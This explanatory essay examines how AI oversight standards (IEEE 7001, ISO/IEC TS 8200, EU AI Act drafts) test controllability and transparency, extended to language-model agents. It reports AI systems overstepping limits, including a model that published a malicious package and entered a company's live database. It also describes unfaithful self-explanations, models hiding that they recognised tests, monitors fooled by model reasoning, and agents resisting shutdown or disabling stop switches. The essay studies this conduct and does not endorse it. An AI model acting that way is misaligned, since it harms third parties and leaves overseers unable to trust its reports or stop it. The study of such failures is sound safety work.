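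The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined IEEE 7001 more closely than most, in its review scoring the draft standard against the proposed AI Act. Two experts independently read each of eight IEEE documents and filled in a questionnaire, then agreed on a score together. Soler Garrido and colleagues describe the score as roughly the breadth of coverage multiplied by its depth. The reviewers did not assess any AI system. They recommended using some of IEEE 7001's logging content in European standards, and thought other documents would have to cover control and the ability to intervene.

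Two other IEEE documents in the same review come closer to measuring effects on people. The draft on algorithmic bias, P7003, includes a process for evaluating complacency in people who oversee a system. It scored only 0.19 for human oversight, half of IEEE 7001's score, because it covers little else on the subject. IEEE 7010 assesses AI's effect on well-being, partly by surveying users. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought its indicators were better suited to tracking broad trends than to assessing the risks of a single product. Such a survey could show a bank that its staff like the loan program, but not whether they catch its mistakes.

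### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

In the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre also tested people, in an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The professionals who had an AI adviser had most of what a checklist would demand. They saw explanations, knew what was wrong with the advice, and could overrule it with one click.

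The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a game in which they received money and chose how much of it to pay back. The researchers then trained programs to predict which applicants would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score, while a "generic" version also used gender and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

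The generic version was also more accurate, at about 91% for hiring and 92% for lending, compared with 84.5% for the fair version in both. Gaudeul and colleagues caution that they had too little data to test the programs on a separate set, so the programs might do worse on new applicants.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair program and 477 had the generic one. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. The screen showed the program's grade for every characteristic, so a professional could see that a man got two plus signs for being male. The researchers also told the generic group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

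The professionals followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair program, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality did not shrink. With the discriminatory program, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. Human review did not stop the program's bias from affecting who got the job or the loan, even though reviewers could see the bias on their screens.

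Even when the program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so they weren't approving everything by reflex either. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the program. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their subjects showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

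These professionals would easily have passed an automation bias test that measured only whether overseers accept recommendations too readily. They ignored a lot of good advice but still accepted enough bad advice to change the outcome. A useful test has to compare the final decisions with and without the system, broken down by the groups that the law protects.

The experiment is limited because the sums of money were small and choosing someone to do arithmetic for five minutes isn't much like hiring a colleague. The payments also rewarded accurate predictions, so a professional who corrected the bias could expect to lose money. That may make the experiment more realistic, because a bank's officers also have targets. Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops, and they put their company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness.

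The participants also said they needed clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A system can have an override button without providing either. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short account from the team behind the study, therefore calls for more than human checks on what an AI suggests.

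### When an explanation makes people worse at checking

Everyone in the experiment who had an AI adviser also saw its explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations helped. Other research gives some reason to doubt that explanations help. The IEEE drafters cite a study in which explainability mechanisms made people over-confident in a model, and Winfield and colleagues think this may add to automation bias. Researchers who want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight describe their own experiment in The Parliament Magazine. Their subjects did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked.

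If these findings hold for robots and loan programs, a manufacturer could raise its product from level 2 to level 3 for users and make those users less likely to notice a mistake. The explanation could still be useful, because people can also err by rejecting good advice. In an invented example of these opposing effects, a loan program gives officers the right recommendation on 80 files and the wrong one on 20, and the officers either accept each recommendation or do the opposite.

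| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 80 |

The explanations have raised the officers' overall accuracy from 70 to 80 but reduced the number of errors they catch from 10 to 4. A vendor would advertise the gain in accuracy, but a regulator who wants the officers to act as a safeguard would care more about the drop in errors caught.

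With explanations, the officers wrongly overrule the program 16 fewer times but miss 6 more of its mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on what each kind of error costs. If missing a mistake costs more than about 2.7 times (16 ÷ 6) as much as overruling good advice, the explanations do more harm than good. That could easily be true of a bank's large loans but not its small ones. A yes-or-no check of whether the program explains itself would not show this.

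Human oversight sometimes works. The article in The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations, child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and the millions of people who have spotted a chatbot's factual errors. In each case, the person probably knew something the system had missed, as when a driver can see a lorry or a social worker has met the family.

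The recruiters and bankers had no such advantage in predicting who would perform well, because the researchers had limited the programs to information that the professionals also saw. In interviews, the professionals said they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. An assessor would do well to ask what information an overseer has that the system lacks before asking whether the overseer is well trained. If the loan officer has only the score and the data behind it, more training may not make her much more accurate.

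But this can't explain why the discrimination got through. The program displayed the penalty for being a woman, so the professionals already had the information they needed to notice it. They still needed a reason to act on it, and perhaps an employer who would support them if they did.

### What a cheap test is good for

One can defend presence tests on the grounds that they cost little, different assessors can repeat them, and they expose gaps. An auditor could complete a short checklist in an afternoon. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare such checklists with experiments on overseers and take both seriously. Their sample checklist items include "There is a stop button" and a statement that the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much.

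The claim about gaps is the most convincing. A failed presence test is close to conclusive, because no one can read a log or press a button that doesn't exist. A pass is much weaker evidence, since it rules out only the most basic kind of failure. The tests are still worth spending an afternoon on in a young industry where many products would presumably fail them.

A pass also means more for some features than for others. In one of the examples accompanying IEEE 7001, the assessor of a medical decision system verifies that it encrypts patients' data in storage and in transit. Encryption protects patients whether or not anyone is paying attention, so little remains to be checked once an assessor has confirmed that it works. A pass means nearly as much for a data logger, because the investigators who read it are trained and have weeks to do so. It means least for explanations, warnings and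 override functions, which Article 14 relies on most heavily and which work only if a busy person makes the right judgement at the right moment.

Different assessors could plausibly agree on whether a robot has a stop button, but agreement on whether its manual is "detailed" is doubtful. An easy way to check would be to have two assessors grade the same robot separately and compare their results before discussing them, much as the Joint Research Centre's experts did with the standards. If the assessors disagreed on a third of the levels, for example, a buyer would know how much weight to give a single assessor's report.

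A checklist can also keep growing without ever achieving its goal. Langer and colleagues point out that an auditor could always add another item, such as a skill the overseer must have or a maximum shift length. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can defend whatever it did as the best option available. For example, the bank whose officer has never overruled the program could cite that record as proof of the program's quality.

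Experiments on overseers can test whether people understand and control a system, but Langer and colleagues think they may be too expensive and too specific to one setting to become routine. Running them requires people trained in psychology or a similar field. The results for a driver who has to stay alert for hours may not apply to a recruiter who has to weigh fairness. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments, or whether to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

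Suppose the bank wants to test whether a new screen design raises the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch from 50% to 70%. With the usual statistical thresholds (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement), it needs about 93 wrong recommendations in each of two groups. If one file in five contains a wrong recommendation, that means 465 files per group, or 930 in total. At 15 minutes per file, the officers would spend about 230 hours on the test, or nearly six weeks of one person's work. The true figure would be higher because some officers are better than others and files read by the same officer aren't independent.

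A large bank can afford that, especially if the alternative is years of bad loans. A company that makes robot teddy bears probably can't, and would learn less from it, since its overseers are parents in thousands of homes. Even the bank's result would slightly overstate how well its officers catch mistakes, because people look harder when they come across a mistake in every fifth file than when they come across one in every hundred.

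The research available to committees is also uneven. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviews 63 publications on how to score AI systems against the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI, which include transparency and human oversight. They found a range of established metrics for fairness, but a lack of surveys with developed criteria for the other principles. A committee that wanted to require a particular test of human oversight would have had few to choose from.

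Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an experiment wherever a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. This is sensible, but it calls for experiments in the wrong cases. A checklist gives its clearest result when every item is ticked, and the recruiters and bankers would have met most of the items. It would be better to choose the method according to risk. If a provider's own risk assessment depends on a person catching the system's errors, the provider should have to show that people like the intended overseers do catch them. If the person is only an extra precaution, a checklist is enough.

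Companies can also learn a lot from ordinary records. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias. A bank that logs both the program's recommendations and its officers' final decisions could compare approval rates for men and women every month at almost no cost. It could also count how often each officer overrules the program and track how those loans turn out. The records are less useful for rejected applicants, because the bank can't find out whether they would have repaid unless it lends to a few of them anyway.

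## Do the tests work for language models and AI agents?

A loan program produces a score, and the bank decides what to do with it. An AI agent built on a language model takes a task in ordinary words, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools. Suppose a small software company asks its agent to fix an error in its billing program, publish the new version and email the 600 customers the old version overcharged.

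An AI agent has two parts, a language model and the software around it. The model reads the record of everything so far and writes the next step as text. The software runs any command the model writes, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The model cannot send an email by itself because it only produces text. This split resembles TS 8200's separation of the control part from the rest of the system, and it helps testers because ordinary software is much easier to test than a language model.

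### States of the surrounding software

ISO/IEC defines a state as "one of several stages or phases of system operation". The billing agent has at least five: waiting for a task, writing the next step, waiting for approval, running a command, and stopped. These fit the four recommendations for choosing states quite well. The company cares which state the agent is in, and a tester can deliberately put it in each one, for example by setting a task that needs approval. "Waiting for approval" lasts until somebody answers. A command may finish within milliseconds, but the tester can substitute a slow one.

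The states are also easy to observe. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and other computer work, can export a record of permission decisions, mode changes and logins (Soldani 2026, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*). Each event carries the identifier of the prompt it belongs to, so an auditor can reconstruct everything that followed from one instruction.

Delegation makes the list of states much longer. Claude Code can hand work to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run. Even ten copies with five states each have 5¹⁰ combined states, or nearly 10 million. A tester would therefore have to check the states of one copy and then confirm that a single stop command reaches every copy and any work the agent has scheduled for later.

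Test results also go out of date quickly. Between 23 August and 12 November 2026, Claude Code went from version 2.1.241 to 2.1.322, an average of one version number a day, while its documentation gained 41 pages and lost 29. A verification report from August could easily describe control points that no longer worked the same way in November.

### States of the model

"Running a command" describes the billing agent equally well whether it is emailing the right customers or has mixed up two lists. To tell these cases apart, a supervisor would need to know something about the model. At each step, a language model computes many numbers, called activations. TS 8200's method would require mapping those numbers to a small set of meaningful states, such as "working from the wrong list". Nobody can fully specify such a set, as ISO/IEC concedes for deep learning in general.

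Even a single state of this kind can be hard to determine. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. An obvious state to monitor would have been whether the model treated its surroundings as real.

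Anthropic's researchers tried to measure this afterwards by cutting off the session record at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, around the 70th of nearly 1,900 actions, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package. It then jumped to about 40% after a "compaction", a routine step that condenses a long record so that the model can still read it.

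A tester could hardly use a state like this one, which is meaningful but drifted for hours and then changed because of routine housekeeping. The percentages also describe the model's answers to a question, which may not reflect what was guiding its actions. The hospital cart didn't need a complete list of states because its red button worked in all of them, and the billing agent needs an equivalent to that button.

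### Where the control points are

Only the first control point in this table works through the model itself.

| Control point | What it does | Does it rely on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, such as "never publish without asking" | Adds text for the model to read | Yes |
| Permission prompt | Holds an action until someone approves or refuses it | No |
| Permission rule | Blocks certain actions or requires approval for them | No |
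| Sandbox | Limits the files and networks that a command can reach | No |
| Stop command | Ends the loop that calls the model | No |
| Withdrawal of passwords and access keys | Makes outside services refuse the agent | No |
| Withdrawal of the model | Leaves the agent with no model to call | No |

According to Soldani, the most persistent mistake in current practice is believing that a written instruction constrains an agent. Claude Code passes a company's instruction file to the model as ordinary text, with no guarantee that the model will comply. How reliably the model follows that text depends on its tendencies. For the purposes of TS 8200, a company that only writes "never publish without asking" in the file has no dependable control over publishing.

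The enforced controls have gaps too. Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands that the agent runs in a terminal, but not its built-in file and web tools, which follow the permission rules instead. By default, most commands inside the sandbox run without a permission prompt. A rule that blocks only the terminal command would pass a test that used only the terminal, so a tester should pick one forbidden action, such as publishing the billing program, and attempt it by every route open to the agent, including the terminal, the browser and any connected service.

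How well permission prompts work depends on the person who answers them. Soldani recommends asking five questions before approving a command, including which files or accounts it touches and whether anyone can reverse it. If an agent asks for approval 120 times a day and each answer takes a minute, the developer spends two hours a day on prompts and will probably start approving them without reading them.

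Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a second program approves or blocks actions in place of a person. TS 8200 permits this, since any authorised external agent can be a controller. Anthropic tested several monitoring programs on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The auto-mode program would have blocked two of them. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When a program acts as controller, testers should check whether it relies on the agent's own account of its actions, because an error in that account can disable the control.

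The last control point in the table usually belongs to the model's provider. The billing company can stop its own agent, but only the provider can withdraw the model from all customers. If the provider has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### What counts as safe after an email has gone out

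A delivery robot standing at the kerb is usually in a safe state, but whether the billing agent is in a safe state once stopped depends on what it has already done. Suppose the agent emails a wrong refund amount to a different customer every two seconds, and the developer notices after three minutes. The stop command works at once, but 90 customers already have the wrong figure. Under TS 8200's definition, a state with unwanted consequences is not safe, so the agent cannot reach a safe state by stopping.

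Users can undo only some of an agent's work. Claude Code saves a checkpoint for each prompt that starts a round of work, and a user can return the conversation, the code or both to that point. But Soldani lists many things that this doesn't undo, including changes to files that only terminal commands have edited, most edits by the agent's copies, messages the agent has sent and code it has already published.

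The Mythos 5 incident shows how quickly an action can become impossible to undo. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but by then 15 outside computers had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that were scanning new packages. One of them leaked its access credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

Stopping the session earlier would have prevented all of this, and there was plenty of time to do it, since more than 1,300 actions separated the decision to publish from the publication. A test of the stop command would have found nothing wrong with it, but nobody was watching for a problem. In its first report on the incidents, from July 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. Three organisations were affected in the incidents known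 at that point, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

For agents, then, the more useful safe state comes before the irreversible step. If the billing company holds every outgoing email for ten minutes, a developer who notices the wrong amounts after three minutes can cancel all 90 messages. The company could also put new code on a private server until someone has tried it. Both measures slow the agent's work, so the company would need to decide which actions to delay.

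Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If it is stopped halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some customers may end up in both databases and others in neither. An all-or-nothing transaction, as in TS 8200, would prevent this. A tester could interrupt the move at several points and check each time that the records are intact.

### "Why did you just do that?"

Winfield and colleagues abbreviate user levels 3 and 4 as the ability to answer "why" and "what if" questions. Any chatbot can do this, so it meets both levels as abbreviated. But IEEE's definition requires answers to be honest and reflect the real causes of the system's behaviour, and the ability to answer doesn't show that a chatbot's answers do so.

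Researchers can test this by interfering with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes such a test on 16 models. A step counted as necessary if removing it changed the answer. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on tasks that included judging the sentiment of a text and solving school mathematics problems. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, between 74% and 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions.

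A written reasoning step can be accurate even if the model didn't need it. For example, a model may need no reasoning to recognize "a delightful film" as praise. But unnecessary steps did not cause the answer, and IEEE's definition concerns what did. The good result for o4-mini is also limited, because every written step can matter while the model leaves out something that mattered more.

A different test looks for such omissions. The tester slips a hint into a multiple-choice question and checks whether a model that follows the hint admits it. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies this method to a wide range of models with published weights, whereas earlier studies covered only two to four models each. An assessor could adapt the test for the billing agent by adding a note to one customer's file that says the customer is a personal friend of the manager. If the refund goes up and the agent's explanation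 doesn't mention the note, the explanation is not honest in IEEE's sense.

Anthropic's researchers did something similar with the Mythos 5 record. In its chain of thought, the model justified its actions by saying that the internet it had reached was simulated. The researchers added evidence that the system was real just before the point where the model committed to its plan, then reran it many times from there. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the actions in question in about 45% of runs, the same as before. The stated reason therefore can't have been the main cause. It did have some effect, because adding a line that flatly identified the target as a live computer on the public internet stopped every attempt to publish the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated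 way to publish it.

Asking the model directly was not much more reliable. When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model conceded some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the concession in 56% of cases. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest, which matters for judging the model but much less for a user who needs to know why an agent emailed 90 people.

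### "What would you do if …?"

Level 4 answers are easier to check, because a tester can create the situation and compare the agent's behaviour with its prediction. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this with 12 models, counting versions with and without extra reasoning separately. They used nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. For each kind of situation, they measured how often a model behaved that way and how often it predicted it would.

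The researchers scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means that predictions and behaviour rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.04, which is practically useless, when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. When the researchers gave them the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's own behaviour at least as well, at 0.28. The newest and largest models predicted their own behaviour no better than the small ones did.

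When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every school and university subject. An assessor using a presence test would record this as a clear reply to a "what would you do if …?" question. The models' errors also tended to make them look better. From a description alone, they understated their own harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 on one set of tests.

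The best predictor of a model's behaviour in the study was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which reached a correlation of 0.53. A buyer would therefore often learn more about an agent from published tests of its competitors than from asking it. This does not hold where models differ most. On one of the two sets of tests that involve breaking policy, the average of the other models had no predictive value (−0.09), and the model's own predictions had almost none (0.11), even when it was given the exact questions. In those tests the questions showed only how a long interaction began, which made prediction harder.

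Earlier research was more encouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a study in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it, which suggested that they had some privileged access to themselves. A later study found no such advantage beyond what a model gains from resembling itself more closely than any other model does. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training. It improved predictions of the behaviour in question but also changed that behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before training.

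A level 4 function can still be useful. If the billing agent predicts that it would ask before emailing more than 100 people, the company can enforce that with a permission rule, which makes the prediction true however well the model can predict its own behavior. For predictions the company cannot enforce, an assessor should stage a sample of the situations and report how often the predictions were right. The assessor should also put the same questions to a different model, because otherwise predictions based on general knowledge about AI agents will look like evidence that the model can predict its own behavior.

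### What investigators can find out afterwards

An agent's record of every command, result and approval provides much of what IEEE 7001 requires for accident investigators. The chain of thought seems to supply the reasons that level 4 calls for, but these can be misleading. Anthropic's July report said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

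Replaying the record with changes is a much better way to find the reasons for a model's behavior. Investigators of an ordinary accident, such as a cart's collision, can't rerun it a hundred times with one sensor reading altered. Anthropic's researchers could do almost exactly that with Mythos 5, though in the longer replays a second model had to imitate the outside systems, which may have affected the results. To run such replays, a company has to keep the exact text the model received, the results of every command and the precise version of the model, rather than just an ordinary summary of events.

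Investigators can also look inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations, the numbers a model computes internally, into sentences. One copy of the model turns the numbers into a description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the activations, but nothing in the training directly requires it to be true or even readable. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so.

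In the Mythos 5 case, such tools added only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic warns that the translations can contain made-up content. It still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

That preference may not last, because newer models put less of their reasoning into words. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on translated activations, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator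 can reasonably use them to decide where to look, then test any suspicion with a replay.

Most of these methods need access that only the model's maker has. Even with a perfect record, the billing company cannot inspect the model's activations, because the model runs on the provider's computers. An assessor who grants the agent level 4 for investigators should at least note whether the logged reasons come only from the model's output or whether someone has checked them by other means.

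### Standards that fit agents

IEEE lists no project for a version of 7001 specific to chatbots or agents. Writers on operating agents don't seem to use IEEE 7001 or TS 8200 much either. Soldani maps Claude Code's controls to 17 outside frameworks. His introduction names, among others, a generative AI profile from the American standards agency NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI and IEEE 7000 on ethical design, but not TS 8200 or IEEE 7001.

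The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does give guidance on agents in its *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December. The primer uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This covers more than TS 8200's condition that a system represent its states to a controller. The billing agent meets that condition by reporting that it is running a command, but it is only monitorable if somebody can also tell that it is using the wrong list. AISI says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops. A committee could already write requirements for stop commands, permission rules and delayed emails, but it would struggle to set a pass mark for monitorability.

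## Do the standards say anything about what an advanced model tends to do?

The standards contain very little about what an advanced model tends to do. TS 8200 and IEEE 7001 include no test of a system's tendencies, and no heading in the European draft on oversight mentions them. On a generous reading, TS 8200 covers a system that refuses orders, but only after it has refused one. The EU addresses tendencies explicitly in a different document, its code of practice for the most advanced models.

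### What "out of control" covers

TS 8200 calls a system out of control when it "cannot" listen for or carry out instructions. Taken literally, this covers only systems that are unable to obey, so it leaves out an AI agent that reads "stop" and is able to stop but keeps working.

ISO/IEC's list of causes is open-ended, so it neither names nor excludes refusal. One of the listed causes, "system defection", is easy to over-read.

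"Defection" here most likely means a defect, though a reader worried about rogue AI could take it as a warning that systems may turn against their operators. The other causes listed are ordinary engineering problems, such as a lost connection or a shortage of resources, and many people who draft international standards write English as a second language. A committee that wanted to warn of betrayal would also be unlikely to do so in an unexplained note to a definition.

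Changing "cannot" to "does not" would bring refusal into the definition, including refusals that people want. For example, a company's chatbot should refuse to give one customer another customer's address. TS 8200 deals with that case, because only an authorised agent counts as a controller. But an authorised employee can still give an instruction that the company's rules forbid. The committee would have to decide which instructions a controllable system must always obey, and the obvious first choice is the instruction to stop.

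The omission fits the purpose of TS 8200, which is to make outside intervention possible when nobody can predict a system's behaviour. It doesn't need to describe that behaviour to do this.

### Whose honesty IEEE 7001 requires

IEEE's definition of transparency requires information to be honest, which seems to rule out a model that misleads people. The drafters mainly had deception by people in mind. Winfield and colleagues trace the idea to principles from a British research funding council, under which robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users". They also say the definition mentions designers because designers are responsible for providing the information. In the robot teddy bear example, the hazard they call deception is that a child comes to believe the bear cares for her.

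That is a real danger, but a manufacturer can avoid it by designing the toy differently. A language model may give a false account of its own actions even though nobody designed it to. The word "honest" covers this case too, but the tests don't, because they check only whether the information is present, not whether it is true.

Level 1 for users comes closest to requiring a statement of tendencies, because it calls for a manual that sets out how a robot will behave in different circumstances. The designers of a cart with four states can write this manual from their specification, but the maker of a language model would have to rely on observation, because nobody specified most of what the model does. The manual's accuracy would then depend on the maker's experiments, which the abbreviated level 1 doesn't require.

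The working group left artificial general intelligence for a later update, which was reasonable in 2021. The latest sensible time to reconsider that is the revision due by the end of 2031, and models are changing much faster than the revision schedule.

### The tendency that the oversight draft does name

In the contents list that DIN publishes for prEN 18229-3, no heading mentions deception, resistance or a system's goals. The only tendency in the headings is automation bias, which is a tendency of the overseer. The main requirements of Article 14 of the AI Act, as Langer and colleagues summarise them, also concern overseers and what they can understand, decide and stop. VDE's list of topics for the earlier combined draft doesn't include the system's own tendencies either.

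A clause with a general heading could still cover such tendencies. A provider working through "identification of risk scenarios" might include an agent that looks for ways around its permission rules. But the provider would have to think of that scenario and be willing to write it down.

If the international guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, adopts TS 8200's definition of an out of control state unchanged, it will have the same gap.

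The European draft on risk management, prEN 18228, leaves more room to cover a model's tendencies. CEN-CENELEC copies the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", so a system can have objectives that nobody wrote down. The provider must also identify the system's characteristics related to risks, which would surely include a tendency to take reckless shortcuts. An annex of about five pages gives examples of hazards.

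Two definitions in the same draft make it easier to overlook such a habit. The first is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which results from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If an agent breaks into a stranger's database while doing the job its owner gave it, nobody has misused it. The second is the "state of the art", which the provider must take into account. CEN-CENELEC defines it as generally accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. Many methods for measuring a model's tendencies are experimental, so a provider could probably leave them out and still follow the draft.

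### When a system refuses an order

A defender of TS 8200 could reasonably reply that it already covers a system that refuses to stop. The second condition for controllability is that a system accepts and carries out instructions, so that its state changes. A system that doesn't stop when told to fails this condition, and the tester doesn't need to know whether the cause was a broken wire or something more like unwillingness. Such a system also fails the definition of controllability, because it doesn't allow its controller to intervene.

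On this reading, TS 8200 covers a system's tendencies through their effects, which is easier than defining disobedience. This approach is also useful in practice, because researchers have found that models sometimes ignore instructions to shut down.

The reading is correct, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to use a system that complies in every test and refuses later. It accurately counts the system as meeting the second condition during testing and as failing it once the system refuses, but the company has to decide before the refusal happens.

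More tests would solve part of the problem. Suppose a tester gives the billing agent 300 stop orders and it obeys them all. If it refused at random once in every hundred orders, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true refusal rate is below 1%. Engineers use much the same reasoning for a switch that occasionally sticks.

The calculation assumes that later orders resemble the ones in the test. If the agent refuses only when stopping would waste many hours of its work, a tester who always stops it within five minutes will never see a refusal, whether the test has 300 trials or 3,000. The assumption also fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently in one.

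A stop command that doesn't rely on the model avoids much of this difficulty, because the tester can examine ordinary software instead of judging whether the model would comply. This is probably the most useful thing TS 8200 offers for advanced systems.

Such a control works only as long as the agent does not interfere with it. An agent with a terminal and passwords could edit the file containing its permission rules, or schedule a task that restarts it an hour after somebody stops it. A tester can find out whether these actions are possible and block the ones she thinks of, but whether the agent would attempt them depends on its tendencies.

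### Having a switch and having no reason to disable it

For more than a decade, AI safety researchers have studied whether advanced AI systems would tend to resist correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though it would normally have reasons to resist. A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it will achieve less of that goal afterward.

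In an invented version of the billing agent example, the agent gets one point for each of 600 customers it emails and chooses whatever gives it the most points on average. There is a 10% chance that somebody will press the stop switch when the agent is halfway through. The agent could disable the switch first, but that would take as long as writing five emails. The designers can compensate the agent with extra points if somebody stops it.

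| Compensation for being stopped | Points if nobody presses | Points if somebody presses | Average if it leaves the switch alone | Points if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 300 | 570 | 595 |
| 300 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 595 |
| 400 | 600 | 700 | 610 | 595 |

Without compensation, the agent does better by disabling the switch. Its only goal is to send emails, and it has no hostility towards anyone or wish to survive. With 400 points of compensation, it does best if somebody stops it, so it has a reason to make people press the switch, perhaps by sending alarming emails. With exactly 300 points, it gains nothing by disabling the switch or by making people press it. Researchers call this approach utility indifference.

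All three versions will stop if a tester presses the switch before the agent has interfered with it. The second condition in TS 8200 therefore gives the same result for all three, even though the first version will disable the switch as soon as it can.

Exact compensation has its own flaw, because it gives the agent no reason to keep the switch working. If the switch broke and repairing it took as long as writing one email, the agent would get 599 points if it repaired the switch and 600 if it didn't, so it would leave the switch broken. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, therefore lists three aims: the AI should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not want to cause anyone to press it.

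The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work by Soares and colleagues, adds that the shutdown behaviour has to carry over to any new subsystems the agent creates. This matters in practice for an agent that delegates work to copies of itself. None of the proposals Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

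In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) deliberately drops one of the three aims. He proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it ever finds a way to escape human control, it will switch itself off rather than harm people. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than it looks.

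Systems that keep learning raise a related problem, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed in their 2016 work on safe interruptibility. Suppose the hospital cart learns its routes from rewards for quick deliveries, and porters often press the red button in one busy corridor. The delays lower its rewards there, so it may learn to prefer routes where no porter can stop it. People would then have fewer chances to press the button, even though it would still pass every test.

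Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the system learn as if the interruptions would not happen again. They showed that Q-learning, a common learning method, already does this. It rates an action by the best outcome that could follow, so a forced stop doesn't lower the corridor's rating. Another method, Sarsa, learns from what actually followed and needs a small change. A requirement that systems learn this way would fit naturally in the part of TS 8200 on continuous learning systems.

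This theory applies less directly to language models. The arithmetic assumes an agent that maximises a known score, and nobody can extract such a score from a language model. Testers can use the theory to decide what to look for, such as whether a model interferes with a switch or neglects it, but they cannot use it to predict how often a given model will do either.

### Models that had no order to refuse

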